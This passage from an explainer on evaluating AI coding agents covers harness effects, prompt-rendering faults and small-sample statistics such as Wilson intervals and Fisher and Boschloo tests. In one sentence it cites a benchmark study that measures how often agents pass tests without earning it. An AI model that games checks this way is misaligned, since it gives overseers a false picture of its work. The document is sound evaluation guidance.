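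Their new version numbers follow a rule that also suits small comparisons. Changing what the agent sees or can use, such as the prompt, tools or memory, means rerunning everything. Changing the checks means regrading the existing artifacts, and changing the documentation requires neither. If someone raises the memory limit after round 3 of the bookkeeper's comparison, all the models have to start again.

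### When the prompt changes unnoticed

The model receives the user's request as part of a longer sequence of tokens, which also contains instructions, earlier steps and tool output. Nguyen uses the term "rendering trap" for a configuration detail that silently changes this sequence while runs still finish and receive scores.

Nguyen was building a local copy of the scoring system for a competition in which agents based on Gemma 4 repair Python projects. Because the model's name on the local server contained "gemma4", the agent software labelled tool results differently from the official system. Nothing crashed, and the success counts looked normal, with 3 and 5 of 24 tasks solved in two local attempts and 4 and 4 on the competition's platform. Nguyen found the fault by comparing token counts. Prompts reconstructed with the wrong label matched the lengths in the server's records in 106 of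 114 calls, while those with the right label never matched.

Another problem occurs when the agent software stores the model's earlier reasoning in a field that the server does not read. The server drops the reasoning without an error message, and the model has to continue without it.

To measure how much such faults matter, Nguyen tested four changes to the prompt, following a plan fixed in advance. Nguyen ran five configurations of the smaller Gemma 4 E4B four times on each of 231 tasks, for a total of 4,620 runs, and detected no change in the success rate. The largest estimated effect was a drop of 2.1 percentage points, with an interval from a drop of 4.4 to a gain of 0.4.

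The changes could still be harmful. With an adjustment for testing four changes at once, the data are consistent with a drop of up to 5.1 percentage points. The model solves about one task in five, so with a drop that large it would lose about a quarter of its successes. Many of the tasks were also probably too hard to reveal any harm. When Nguyen ran an unchanged agent eight times on 128 other tasks, it never solved 83 of them, and a worse prompt can't lower a success rate of zero. A stronger model that works for longer might also lose more when its earlier reasoning is removed.

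A setup problem triggered by a model's name affects only that model, so it biases the comparison. Nguyen wrote eight automatic checks that compare a local setup's requests with the official ones, and they caught 317 of 325 deliberate faults. The eight missed faults changed the prompt template without changing its length. For a small comparison, it is often enough to save the first few requests sent to each model and read them side by side.

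### How much of the result belongs to the harness

The success rate of model $m$ in harness $h$ can be split into four parts:

$$p_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is what the model adds in every harness, and $\beta_h$ is what the harness adds for every model. The last term, the interaction $\gamma_{mh}$, is how much better or worse this model does in this harness than the other parts predict. If models A and B use the same harness, the difference between them is

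$$(\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{Ah} - \gamma_{Bh})$$

Running every model in the same harness cancels out the harness's general quality, but not its interaction with the model, which is how much better or worse a particular model does in that harness than its and the harness's general quality would predict. A ranking from one harness may therefore not hold in another. *MedicalHarness* (2026) estimated that, on medical tasks, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variance in outcomes, the harness for 12 percent, their interaction for 12 percent and run-to-run variation for the remaining 18 percent.

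Liu and Han found that the choice of harness mostly made little difference on coding tasks. They tested Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, and repeated identical runs to measure how much results varied by chance. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13 percent, while switching the model changed 26 percent. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference above 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model.

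One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, with which OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. When a response reached its maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 of 146 runs, which suggests, but does not prove, that the cut-offs were part of the cause (p = 0.076).

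Liu and Han's counts also contain a pair of models whose order depends on the harness. Each figure in this table combines two runs over the 45 hard tasks:

| Harness | HY4-Preview | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 47 of 90 | 47 of 90 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 50 of 90 | 41 of 90 |
| OpenCode | 45 of 90 | 54 of 90 |

Chance may explain part of the reversal, because this is the most striking of the 21 possible pairs and the comparison used only 45 tasks. DeepSeek scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on these tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

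HarnessTax, a study by UC Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab and the evaluation company Arena, tested 21 pairs of model and harness and also found that harnesses mainly affect cost. According to PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), success rates barely changed but costs differed by up to five times. Fuentes Leone (2026), in *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness*, gives the example of Claude Fable 5, which passed about 97 percent of tasks in all three harnesses but cost twice as much in Claude Code as in the minimal harness Pi. However, a 97 percent success rate leaves little room for a better harness to improve it. Liu and Han found cost differences ranging from under 10 percent to three or four times, depending on the model.

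Some harness features help some models more than others. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in 176 settings, using a harness whose parts could be switched on and off. A tool for keeping a written plan raised the success of weaker models but mainly lowered the cost for stronger ones. Ready-made tools for reading and editing files helped models that were poor at writing shell commands, while models that were good at it did about as well without those tools and cost less to run.

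Fan and colleagues also found that methods for shortening the conversation mattered most when the model's context window was small. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), a model limited to 20,480 tokens solved 43 of 169 tasks when the harness supplied the full conversation, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool output and responded to repeated or stalled work.

The biggest score swings come from outside coding. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, a study separate from Berkeley's, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models operate desktop programs through two sets of commands for clicking and typing. Kimi K3 scored 87.7 with the first set and 32.7 with the second, while Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 28.9 and 81.6, so the ranking reversed. Some failures were trivial format errors, such as writing a screen position as [780] where the harness accepted only 780. Models got three attempts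 but no error messages. When Zhao and colleagues added the messages, models recovered from most format errors. A coding harness that returns error messages will probably produce smaller swings.

### One common harness or each vendor's own

Running every model in the same harness shows which model works better in that harness. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science agents, does this because harnesses differ in their tools, file access and handling of failed steps. This comparison suits a team that builds its own agent or has already chosen a harness. Running each model in its vendor's harness shows which product works better, which is what a bookkeeper choosing between Claude Code and Codex needs to know.

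The two designs can disagree. The finance-software company Ramp ran models in their own harnesses and in a generic one that offered only a command line. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) lists the models with the largest and smallest losses in the generic harness:

| Model | Own harness | Generic harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 points |
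| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

GPT-6.1 Terra is 2.6 points ahead of Opus 5.5 when each uses its own harness and 10.6 points behind in the generic one. micjm concludes that the best models lose little in a generic harness, but this holds only roughly. Terra and Muse Wonder score almost the same on the general ability index that micjm uses (42 and 41), yet Terra loses 9.8 points and Muse Wonder 0.8. These six models are also at the extremes of Ramp's chart, where chance differences tend to look largest.

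A shared harness can still favor some models. If one vendor made it, the other vendors' models may have to connect through a translation layer. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one. Before the comparison, it is worth checking that every model can read a file, edit it and run a command in the harness.

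An evaluator who hasn't decided on a harness can test every combination of model and harness, as *Skill Roulette* did with two models and four harnesses. Testing two models in two harnesses, with five runs per combination, takes 20 runs. The evaluator should report all four success rates, because their average would hide any interaction between model and harness.

The choice of harness can matter a lot, even on a single task. In Jain's test, reported in *Harnesses pay where models vary*, GPT-6 Sol built a working service in all ten runs, with or without an added harness that guided the agent and tested its work. A cheaper model succeeded in three of ten runs without the added harness and in all ten with it. The harness also supplied detailed specifications with worked examples, so some of the gain may have come from a clearer request.

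## What five runs show about one model's success rate

If a model builds the bookkeeper's tool successfully in four of five runs, its observed success rate is 80 percent. But the bookkeeper cares about the rate over all the runs the model might make in future, and many rates could easily have produced four successes in five.

### How often each result occurs

If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the number of successes $c$ in five runs follows the binomial distribution:

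$$P(c) = \binom{5}{c}\,p^c\,(1-p)^{5-c}$$

The first factor counts the possible orders. Four successes can occur in five ways, for example, because any one of the five runs can be the failure. The formula gives these chances for three true success rates:

| True rate | 0/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 16% | 31% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| 70% | 0.2% | 3% | 13% | 31% | 36% | 17% |
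| 90% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1% | 7% | 33% | 59% |

A model with a true success rate of 70 percent succeeds in all five runs 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵ = 0.168). A result of 4/5 is almost as likely at a true rate of 90 percent as at 70 percent, so it is weak evidence for either rate over the other.

### Which rates fit each result

An interval gives the range of success rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, approximates the binomial distribution with a normal curve. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly, so statisticians often call it exact. A Bayesian interval also needs a prior, a distribution describing what one believes about the rate before seeing any runs. The one below uses a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

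| Result | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/5 | 0–43% | 0–52% | 0.4–46% |
| 1/5 | 4–62% | 0.5–72% | 4–64% |
| 2/5 | 12–77% | 5–85% | 12–78% |
| 3/5 | 23–88% | 15–95% | 22–88% |
| 4/5 | 38–96% | 28–99.5% | 36–96% |
| 5/5 | 57–100% | 48–100% | 54–99.6% |

The lower ends for 5/5 are easy to work out by hand. Clopper-Pearson looks for the rate at which five successes in a row would happen only 2.5 percent of the time (the other 2.5 percent of the permitted error belongs to the upper end):

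$$p^5 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/5} \approx 0.478$$

Wilson looks for the rate that lies exactly 1.96 standard errors below the observed share, which here is 1. It calculates the standard error from the candidate rate $p$:

$$1-p = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{5}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1-p = \frac{3.84\,p}{5} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{5}{5+3.84} \approx 0.566$$

The middle step squares both sides and divides by $1-p$. For other results the same condition gives a quadratic equation. With $\hat p$ for the observed share, $n$ for the number of runs and $z = 1.96$, its two solutions are

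$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

A model with a perfect score could therefore still fail more than four times in ten. The Wilson interval for 4/5 is 59 percentage points wide and includes success rates below 50% as well as rates close to 100%. Comparing two such intervals by eye is also a poor way to decide whether two models differ. That decision needs a test that uses both counts.

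Doubling the number of runs helps less than one might hope. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which has language models generate control policies for robots, uses ten trials per method and task and lists the Wilson interval for every possible count. At 8/10 the interval still runs from 49 to 94 percent. *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reverse-engineer the strategies of game-playing programs, describes its own five runs as a small sample and cites research suggesting that pass rates for a single question settle at around 30 runs. The Wilson formula gives a sense of what that would buy:

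| Runs | Interval if 80% succeed | Interval if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38–96% | 57–100% |
| 10 | 49–94% | 72–100% |
| 30 | 63–90% | 89–100% |
| 100 | 71–87% | 96–100% |

### Why the usual formula fails

Many people learn a simpler formula, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. At 5/5, $1-\hat p$ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval is 100 to 100 percent, which wrongly implies that five runs are enough to prove the model never fails. At 4/5, the standard error is 0.179 and the interval is 45 to 115 percent.

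Every result from five runs has these problems. The interval extends below 0 or above 100 percent when the share of successes or the share of failures is below $1/(1+n/z^2)$ (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). For $n = 5$ this threshold is 43 percent. One of the two shares is always 40 percent or less, so even 3/5 gives an upper end of 103 percent.

Cutting the interval off at 100 percent would hide the second fault without fixing the first. The Wald formula estimates the variation between runs from the same few results, and five successes contain no variation. The Wilson interval avoids this problem by using the variation expected at each candidate rate. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which measures how often agents pass tests without earning it, uses Wilson intervals for this reason. Many of its observed rates are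 close to zero, and if an event was never observed, the Wald interval would contain only zero, as if the event could never happen.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same weakness. It repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much their averages vary. If all five results are successes, every new sample is also five successes, and the interval again has zero width.

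### How often the intervals are right

The coverage of a method is the share of its intervals that contain the true rate. A 95 percent interval should have a coverage of about 95 percent. With only six possible results, one can calculate this directly by adding up the probabilities of the results whose intervals contain the true rate:

| True rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
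| 50% | 94% | 94% | 100% |
| 70% | 80% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 97% | 14% | 86% | 99% |

For a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time, the Wald interval misses the true rate in most five-run trials, because 59 percent of them end in 5/5 and produce an interval containing only 100 percent. The Wilson interval includes the true rate much more often, but it also becomes less reliable when that rate is close to 100 percent. For example, its interval for 4/5 ends just below 97 percent, so if the true rate is 97 percent, only trials with a perfect score produce an interval that includes it.

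Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, averaged the coverage over all true rates from 0 to 100 percent:

| Runs | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

A common correction for small samples replaces 1.96 with the larger multiplier from the t-distribution, but it raised the Wald figure at five runs only to 66.4 percent. For hand calculation, Agresti and Coull suggest adding two successes and two failures before applying the Wald formula. Four successes in five runs then become six in nine, which gives an interval of 36 to 97 percent, close to Wilson's.

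Bowyer and colleagues obtained similar results in simulations designed with language model evaluations in mind. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each combination of rate and sample size (3, 10, 30 or 100), and computed intervals for all 80,000 sets. In the small samples, the Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate much less often than their stated confidence level. Even with 100 results, the 95 percent Wald interval contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to the stated level even with three results.

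Those simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian interval, because the true rates came from the uniform distribution it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but the excess width shrank quickly as the samples grew. An interval that is too wide makes the evaluator too cautious, which is usually less serious than the false certainty the Wald interval gives.

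Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested a longer list of methods while building evalstats, a free Python package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations used twelve success rates from 2 to 98 percent. With 15 results, coverage was as follows:

| Method | Coverage at 15 results |
|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% |
| Wilson | 95.6% |
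| Jeffreys (Bayesian) | 96.3% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% |

The Wald figure is lower than the 81.9 percent that Agresti and Coull found for the same sample size, probably because many of Arawjo's twelve rates are near 0 or 100 percent, where the formula is least accurate. In repeated samples from real benchmark results, Wald intervals contained the true rate 84.9 percent of the time and Wilson intervals 96.1 percent.

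Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail results and advises strongly against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 results. The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results, so it would not analyse five runs. This cutoff is a cautious choice for the whole package, which also runs significance tests and corrects for biased graders, and it doesn't mean that Wilson intervals are unreliable below 15 results.

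The remaining choice is between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40 and calls Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative". Wilson is the better default for describing five runs. Clopper-Pearson is preferable for a buyer who would face serious consequences if a model's reliability were overstated, because its coverage never falls below 95 percent, whatever the true rate. Wilson's coverage falls below 95 percent for very reliable models, which are the ones that buyer is looking for.

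### What a Bayesian interval adds

If many evaluators each made five runs and computed a 95 percent confidence interval, such as Wilson's, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate. That percentage describes the method and isn't the probability that one particular interval contains the true rate. A Bayesian (or credible) interval does give that probability, if one accepts the prior.

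The 17 percent figure above is the probability that a model with a 70 percent success rate scores 5/5. People easily misread it as the probability that a model that scored 5/5 has a success rate of 70 percent or less. That probability also depends on how common models with such rates were to begin with, which the prior describes.

With a uniform prior, the distribution of $p$ after $c$ successes in $n$ runs is

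$$p \sim \text{Beta}(1+c,\; 1+n-c)$$

If a model succeeds in all five runs, and we assume a uniform prior on its true success rate, the probability that the rate is below $x$ is $x^6$. There is a 12 percent chance that the true rate is below 70 percent, and a 53 percent chance that it is below 90 percent.

The mean of the distribution is $(c+1)/(n+2)$, as if the evaluator had seen one extra success and one extra failure. After five successes in five runs, the mean is 6/7, or 86 percent. The two imaginary runs make up two-sevenths of the evidence in this case, but they would make up only about 2 percent after 100 real runs.

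Different priors can therefore give different answers with five runs. The Jeffreys prior adds only half a success and half a failure, which raises the lower end for 5/5 from 54 to 62 percent. Brown and colleagues consider the Jeffreys limit too high when every run succeeds and suggest replacing it with the Clopper-Pearson limit, $0.025^{1/n}$, which is 48 percent for 5/5.

A prior based on experience can outweigh the new runs. Suppose an evaluator starts from the uniform prior and adds 20 earlier runs on similar projects, of which 16 succeeded. If the model then fails all five runs on the new project, its estimated success rate is still 63 percent (17/27). That estimate may be sensible if the projects are alike, but it could also hide that the model can't do the new one. A uniform prior for every model is easier to defend in a comparison.

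The interval for 5/5 ends at 99.6 percent only because it cuts 2.5 percent from each side of the distribution. Five successes in five runs are no evidence against a success rate of 100 percent. Cutting the whole 5 percent from the lower side gives an interval of 61 to 100 percent, which describes the result better.

### Finding common faults

Five runs are more useful for discovering what goes wrong, because a single occurrence is enough to show that a fault exists. If a fault appears in a share $f$ of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in five is $1-(1-f)^5$:

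| Share of runs with the fault | Chance of seeing it in five runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 30% | 83% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

If a model mishandles malformed lines in 30 percent of its tools, the bookkeeper will probably notice after five runs. If it does so in only 10 percent, the bookkeeper is more likely to miss the fault than notice it. Both estimates assume that the checks detect the fault whenever it occurs.

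A fault that doesn't appear in five runs may still be common, since zero occurrences in five runs give a Wilson interval of 0 to 43 percent. If the agent never deleted a user's file in five runs, that is very little evidence about whether it is safe to leave it alone with valuable data.

### Showing that a model is reliable

The numbers in the last column also answer a question about reliability. To show with 95 percent confidence that a success rate exceeds some value $p_0$, a model at exactly $p_0$ must have at most a 5 percent chance of passing every run:

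$$p_0^{\,n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p_0}$$

| Rate to exceed | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, $n$ successes without a failure put the failure rate below roughly $3/n$ at 95 percent confidence. This approximation is poor for very small samples. For five successes, it gives an upper bound of 60 percent, while the exact calculation gives 45 percent ($0.05^{1/5} = 0.55$). The corresponding lower bound of 55 percent on the success rate is higher than Clopper-Pearson's 48 percent because a claim about a minimum can put all 5 percent of the permitted error at the lower end.

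The evaluator has to fix the number of runs and permitted failures in advance, because someone who starts counting again after each failure will eventually see 29 successes in a row from almost any model that succeeds fairly often. Even a model with a true success rate of 95 percent has only a 23 percent chance of completing 29 runs without a failure. A team that wants to confirm a claim of 90 percent should therefore either plan more runs and allow some failures, or expect to reject many models that meet the standard.

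### Estimating repeated success from five runs

The bookkeeper may want to know how often three runs in a row would all succeed (pass^3). If four of five runs succeed, four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.4, whereas cubing the observed rate gives 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

| $k$ | Estimate of pass^k by counting | Observed rate to the power $k$ | Range from the Wilson interval |
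|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.14–0.93 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.05–0.90 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.02–0.86 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.01–0.83 |

The last column shows both ends of the Wilson interval for 4/5, each raised to the power $k$. The two estimates of pass^3 differ little compared with the width of this range, so the choice of formula matters less than having only five runs. For pass@2, counting gives an estimate of 100 percent, because any two of the five runs include at least one success, but the range based on the Wilson interval is 61 to 99.9 percent.

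Five runs of one task can only give a pass^5 estimate of 0 or 1. If the true success rate is 80 percent, pass^5 is 0.33, so either estimate is far off. After five successes in five runs, the estimate is 1, but at the lower end of the Wilson interval, the chance of another five straight successes is 6 percent.

In *BC-Bench*, Sun and Hansen (2026) averaged such estimates over 101 tasks in which agents tried to fix bugs in Microsoft's business software, with five runs of each task per configuration. They chose five runs to balance reliability and cost, after trying ten on an earlier version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 in GitHub Copilot fixed 65.1 percent of the bugs in an average run. It fixed 51 of the 101 bugs all five times, a pass^5 of 50.5 percent. In Claude Code, the same model had a higher average (68.5 percent) but fixed 50 bugs all five times.

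## Comparing the success counts of two or more models

Suppose model A builds the bookkeeper's tool in all five runs and model B in three of five. The observed rates differ by 40 percentage points, but equally good models often produce a gap that large. If both models succeed 70 percent of the time and each gets five runs, their success counts differ by two or more in 30 percent of comparisons.

### Fisher's exact test by hand

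Fisher's exact test assumes that both models have the same success rate (the null hypothesis). In the example, the ten runs contain eight successes and two failures. Under this assumption, any two of the ten runs are equally likely to be the failures, which gives $\binom{10}{2} = 45$ possibilities. Both failures belong to B in 10 of these, both belong to A in another 10, and each model has one failure in the remaining 25.

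The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as uneven as the observed one. A two-sided p-value counts uneven results in either direction, so here it is (10 + 10)/45 = 0.44. In general, if the two models have $s$ successes between them, the probability that $a$ of these belong to A is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\binom{5}{a}\binom{5}{s-a}}{\binom{10}{s}}$$

and the two-sided p-value is the sum of these probabilities over every split that is no more likely than the observed one. For 5/5 against 1/5, this gives (5 + 5)/210 = 0.048.

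| Model A | B: 0/5 | B: 1/5 | B: 2/5 | B: 3/5 | B: 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 0.008 | 0.048 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 4/5 | 0.048 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/5 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By convention, a difference is "significant" if the p-value is below 0.05. With three runs each, no result can be significant, since even 3/3 against 0/3 gives p = 2/20 = 0.10. With four runs each, only 4/4 against 0/4 is significant (p = 0.029). With five runs each, the counts have to differ by at least four.

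Giving only one model an extra run can make a difference harder to detect. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) gives an example with a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only, at the 2.5 percent level. With four runs each, the result is significant only if the first model succeeds in all four and the second fails all four. If the second model gets a fifth run, the result is significant only if it fails that run too. If the true success rates are 90 and 50 percent, the extra run lowers the chance of a significant result from 4 to 2 percent.

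### Why the test is cautious, and what Barnard and Boschloo change

A test at the 5 percent level should raise a false alarm in at most 5 percent of comparisons between equally good models. With five runs per model, Fisher's test raises far fewer. Its false-alarm rate is 2.1 percent when both models have a 50 percent success rate, 1.2 percent when both have a 70 percent rate and 0.05 percent when both have a 90 percent rate. Because the test is this strict, it also misses many real differences.

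One reason is that small samples have few possible results. If the ten runs contain eight successes, the p-value can only be 0.44 or 1, so the test can't find a difference no matter how the successes are divided between the models. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* calls the resulting conservatism "truly problematic".

Fisher's test also considers only results with the same total number of successes as the observed result. This suits the experiment often used to explain the test, in which a woman tasted eight cups of tea and tried to pick out the four with the milk poured in first. She knew there were four, so the total was fixed. In a comparison of models, the evaluator fixes the number of runs but not the number of successes. The *Fisher's exact test* page in the documentation of SciPy, a free Python library, warns that the test is conservative in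 such cases.

Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether a test should consider only results with the same total number of successes as the one observed. Defenders of Fisher's approach say it should, because the total gives almost no information about which model is better. Critics reply that another five runs per model could produce a different total, and that a test's false-alarm rate should describe the experiment people actually run. Fay and Hunsberger report that there is still no consensus.

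George Barnard proposed a test in 1945 that lets the total vary, and R. D. Boschloo proposed another in 1970. Both consider all 36 possible pairs of counts. For every success rate $p$ that the two models might share, they calculate the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and the p-value is the highest of these probabilities. Boschloo's test measures how extreme a result is by its Fisher p-value, which we can write as $F$:

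$$p_{\text{Boschloo}} = \max_{0 \le p \le 1} P_p\big(F(\text{new result}) \le F(\text{observed result})\big)$$

If one model succeeds in 5/5 runs and the other in 0/5, the only results this extreme are the observed one and the reverse. Their combined probability is $2p^5(1-p)^5$, which reaches its maximum of 2/1024, or about 0.002, at $p = 0.5$.

A simpler correction, the mid-p value, counts only half the probability of the observed result. It doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 5 percent, but Fay and Hunsberger consider it a good approximation to the more powerful exact tests.

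| Result | Fisher | Mid-p | Boschloo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 against 0/5 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 5/5 against 1/5 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| 5/5 against 2/5 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 0.062 |
| 4/5 against 1/5 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5/5 against 3/5 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

A common version of Barnard's test gives the same p-values as Boschloo's for these five results. These p-values are much lower than Fisher's, but the same results are significant at the 0.05 level.

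The choice of test matters more if the evaluator decided beforehand to test only whether a new model is better than the current one. The one-sided p-values are half of those in the table. For 5/5 against 2/5, Fisher's test gives 0.083 and Boschloo's gives 0.031, so only Boschloo's result is significant at the 5 percent level. If the true success rates are 90 and 50 percent, using Boschloo's test instead of Fisher's raises the chance of detecting the difference from 12 to 31 percent.

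The advantage extends beyond tiny samples. In *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025) searched for the one-sided test with the highest average chance of detecting a difference, treating all pairs of success rates as equally likely. Their test gained up to 35 percent in power over Fisher's while keeping the false-alarm rate within its limit. Boschloo's test is easier for most evaluators to use because SciPy includes it.

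### The probability that one model is better

Someone choosing a model usually wants to know how likely it is that model A is better than model B. A Bayesian analysis can estimate that probability, but a p-value can't, because it is calculated by assuming that the models are equal.

With a uniform prior, the probability that A's rate is below $x$ after five successes in five runs is $x^6$. B's rate, after three successes in five, follows a Beta(4, 3) distribution. The probability that A is worse than B is therefore the average of $x^6$ over B's distribution:

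$$P(p_A < p_B) = E\left[p_B^{\,6}\right] = \frac{4\cdot5\cdot6\cdot7\cdot8\cdot9}{7\cdot8\cdot9\cdot10\cdot11\cdot12} = \frac{1}{11}$$

A is thus better with a probability of 10/11, or 91 percent.

| Result | Probability that the leading model is better |
|---|---|
| 5/5 against 4/5 | 77% |
| 5/5 against 3/5 | 91% |
| 5/5 against 2/5 | 97% |
| 4/5 against 3/5 | 73% |
| 4/5 against 2/5 | 88% |
| 4/5 against 1/5 | 96% |

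A 91 percent probability that A has the higher success rate is compatible with a p-value of 0.44. The p-value is high because two equal models would often produce a gap this large. The Bayesian probability is calculated over pairs of unequal rates, and A is ahead in most of the pairs that could have produced this result.

The two calculations are also closely related. Bowyer and colleagues cite Altham's 1969 proof that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with a very cautious prior. In this example, that prior adds one imaginary failure to A's results and one imaginary success to B's. The probability that A is worse is then exactly 0.22, which is also the one-sided p-value (half of 0.44). The uniform prior also adds an imaginary success to A's results and an imaginary failure to B's, which lowers the probability to 0.09.

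The 91 percent depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. Suppose each model had already succeeded in six of eight runs on similar projects. If the evaluator adds those runs to the uniform prior, the probability that A is better falls to 81 percent.

The uniform prior also rules out the possibility that two models have exactly the same success rate. That is reasonable for models from different companies, but less so for two settings of the same model. Suppose the evaluator gives a 50 percent chance beforehand that the setting makes no difference. If setting A then succeeds in 5/5 runs and setting B in 3/5, the chance of no difference is still 42 percent, while the chance that A is better is only 53 percent and the chance that B is better is 5 percent. The result is weak evidence that the settings differ at all, but if they do, A is probably better.

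The size of the difference is also very uncertain. With uniform priors, the 95 percent interval for A's rate minus B's runs from −15 to +69 points. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Bayesian intervals of this kind contained the true difference about as often as they should, even in small samples. Wald intervals did much worse. For 5/5 against 2/5, the Wald interval runs from 17 to 103 points, which wrongly suggests that B can't be better.

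Whether 91 percent is enough to act on depends on the consequences of being wrong. If the two models cost the same and the bookkeeper can switch back later, choosing A is sensible, since the bookkeeper has to use one of them and A is more likely to be better. A company that would have to retrain its staff might switch only for an improvement of at least 10 points. The probability of that is 81 percent, so the company may reasonably want more runs first. A probability of 91 percent would be far too low to support a public claim that A is better.

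### How often five runs point the wrong way

Before the first run, we can assume true success rates for both models and calculate how often a comparison of this size will identify the better one. We multiply the binomial probabilities of the two counts in each of the 36 possible pairs, then add the products for the pairs that identify the better model.

| True rates | Better model leads | Tie | Better model trails | Fisher's test finds a difference |
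|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 64% | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| 90% and 50% | 88% | 10% | 3% | 12% |
| 90% and 10% | over 99% | under 1% | under 0.1% | 74% |

If two models have true success rates of 80 and 60 percent, someone who picks the one with more successes and flips a coin after a tie will still choose the worse model a quarter of the time, compared with half the time by guessing.

The last column shows the power of the comparison, which is the probability that a test detects a real difference. Many researchers aim for a power of 80 percent. With five runs per model, the power is below that even when one model succeeds nine times as often as the other.

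*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that significant results from low-powered experiments tend to exaggerate the true effect. With five runs per model, a significant difference is always at least four successes, or 80 percentage points. If the true difference is 20 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it at least fourfold.

### How many runs a comparison needs

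If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their average is $\bar p$, the number of runs needed per model is approximately

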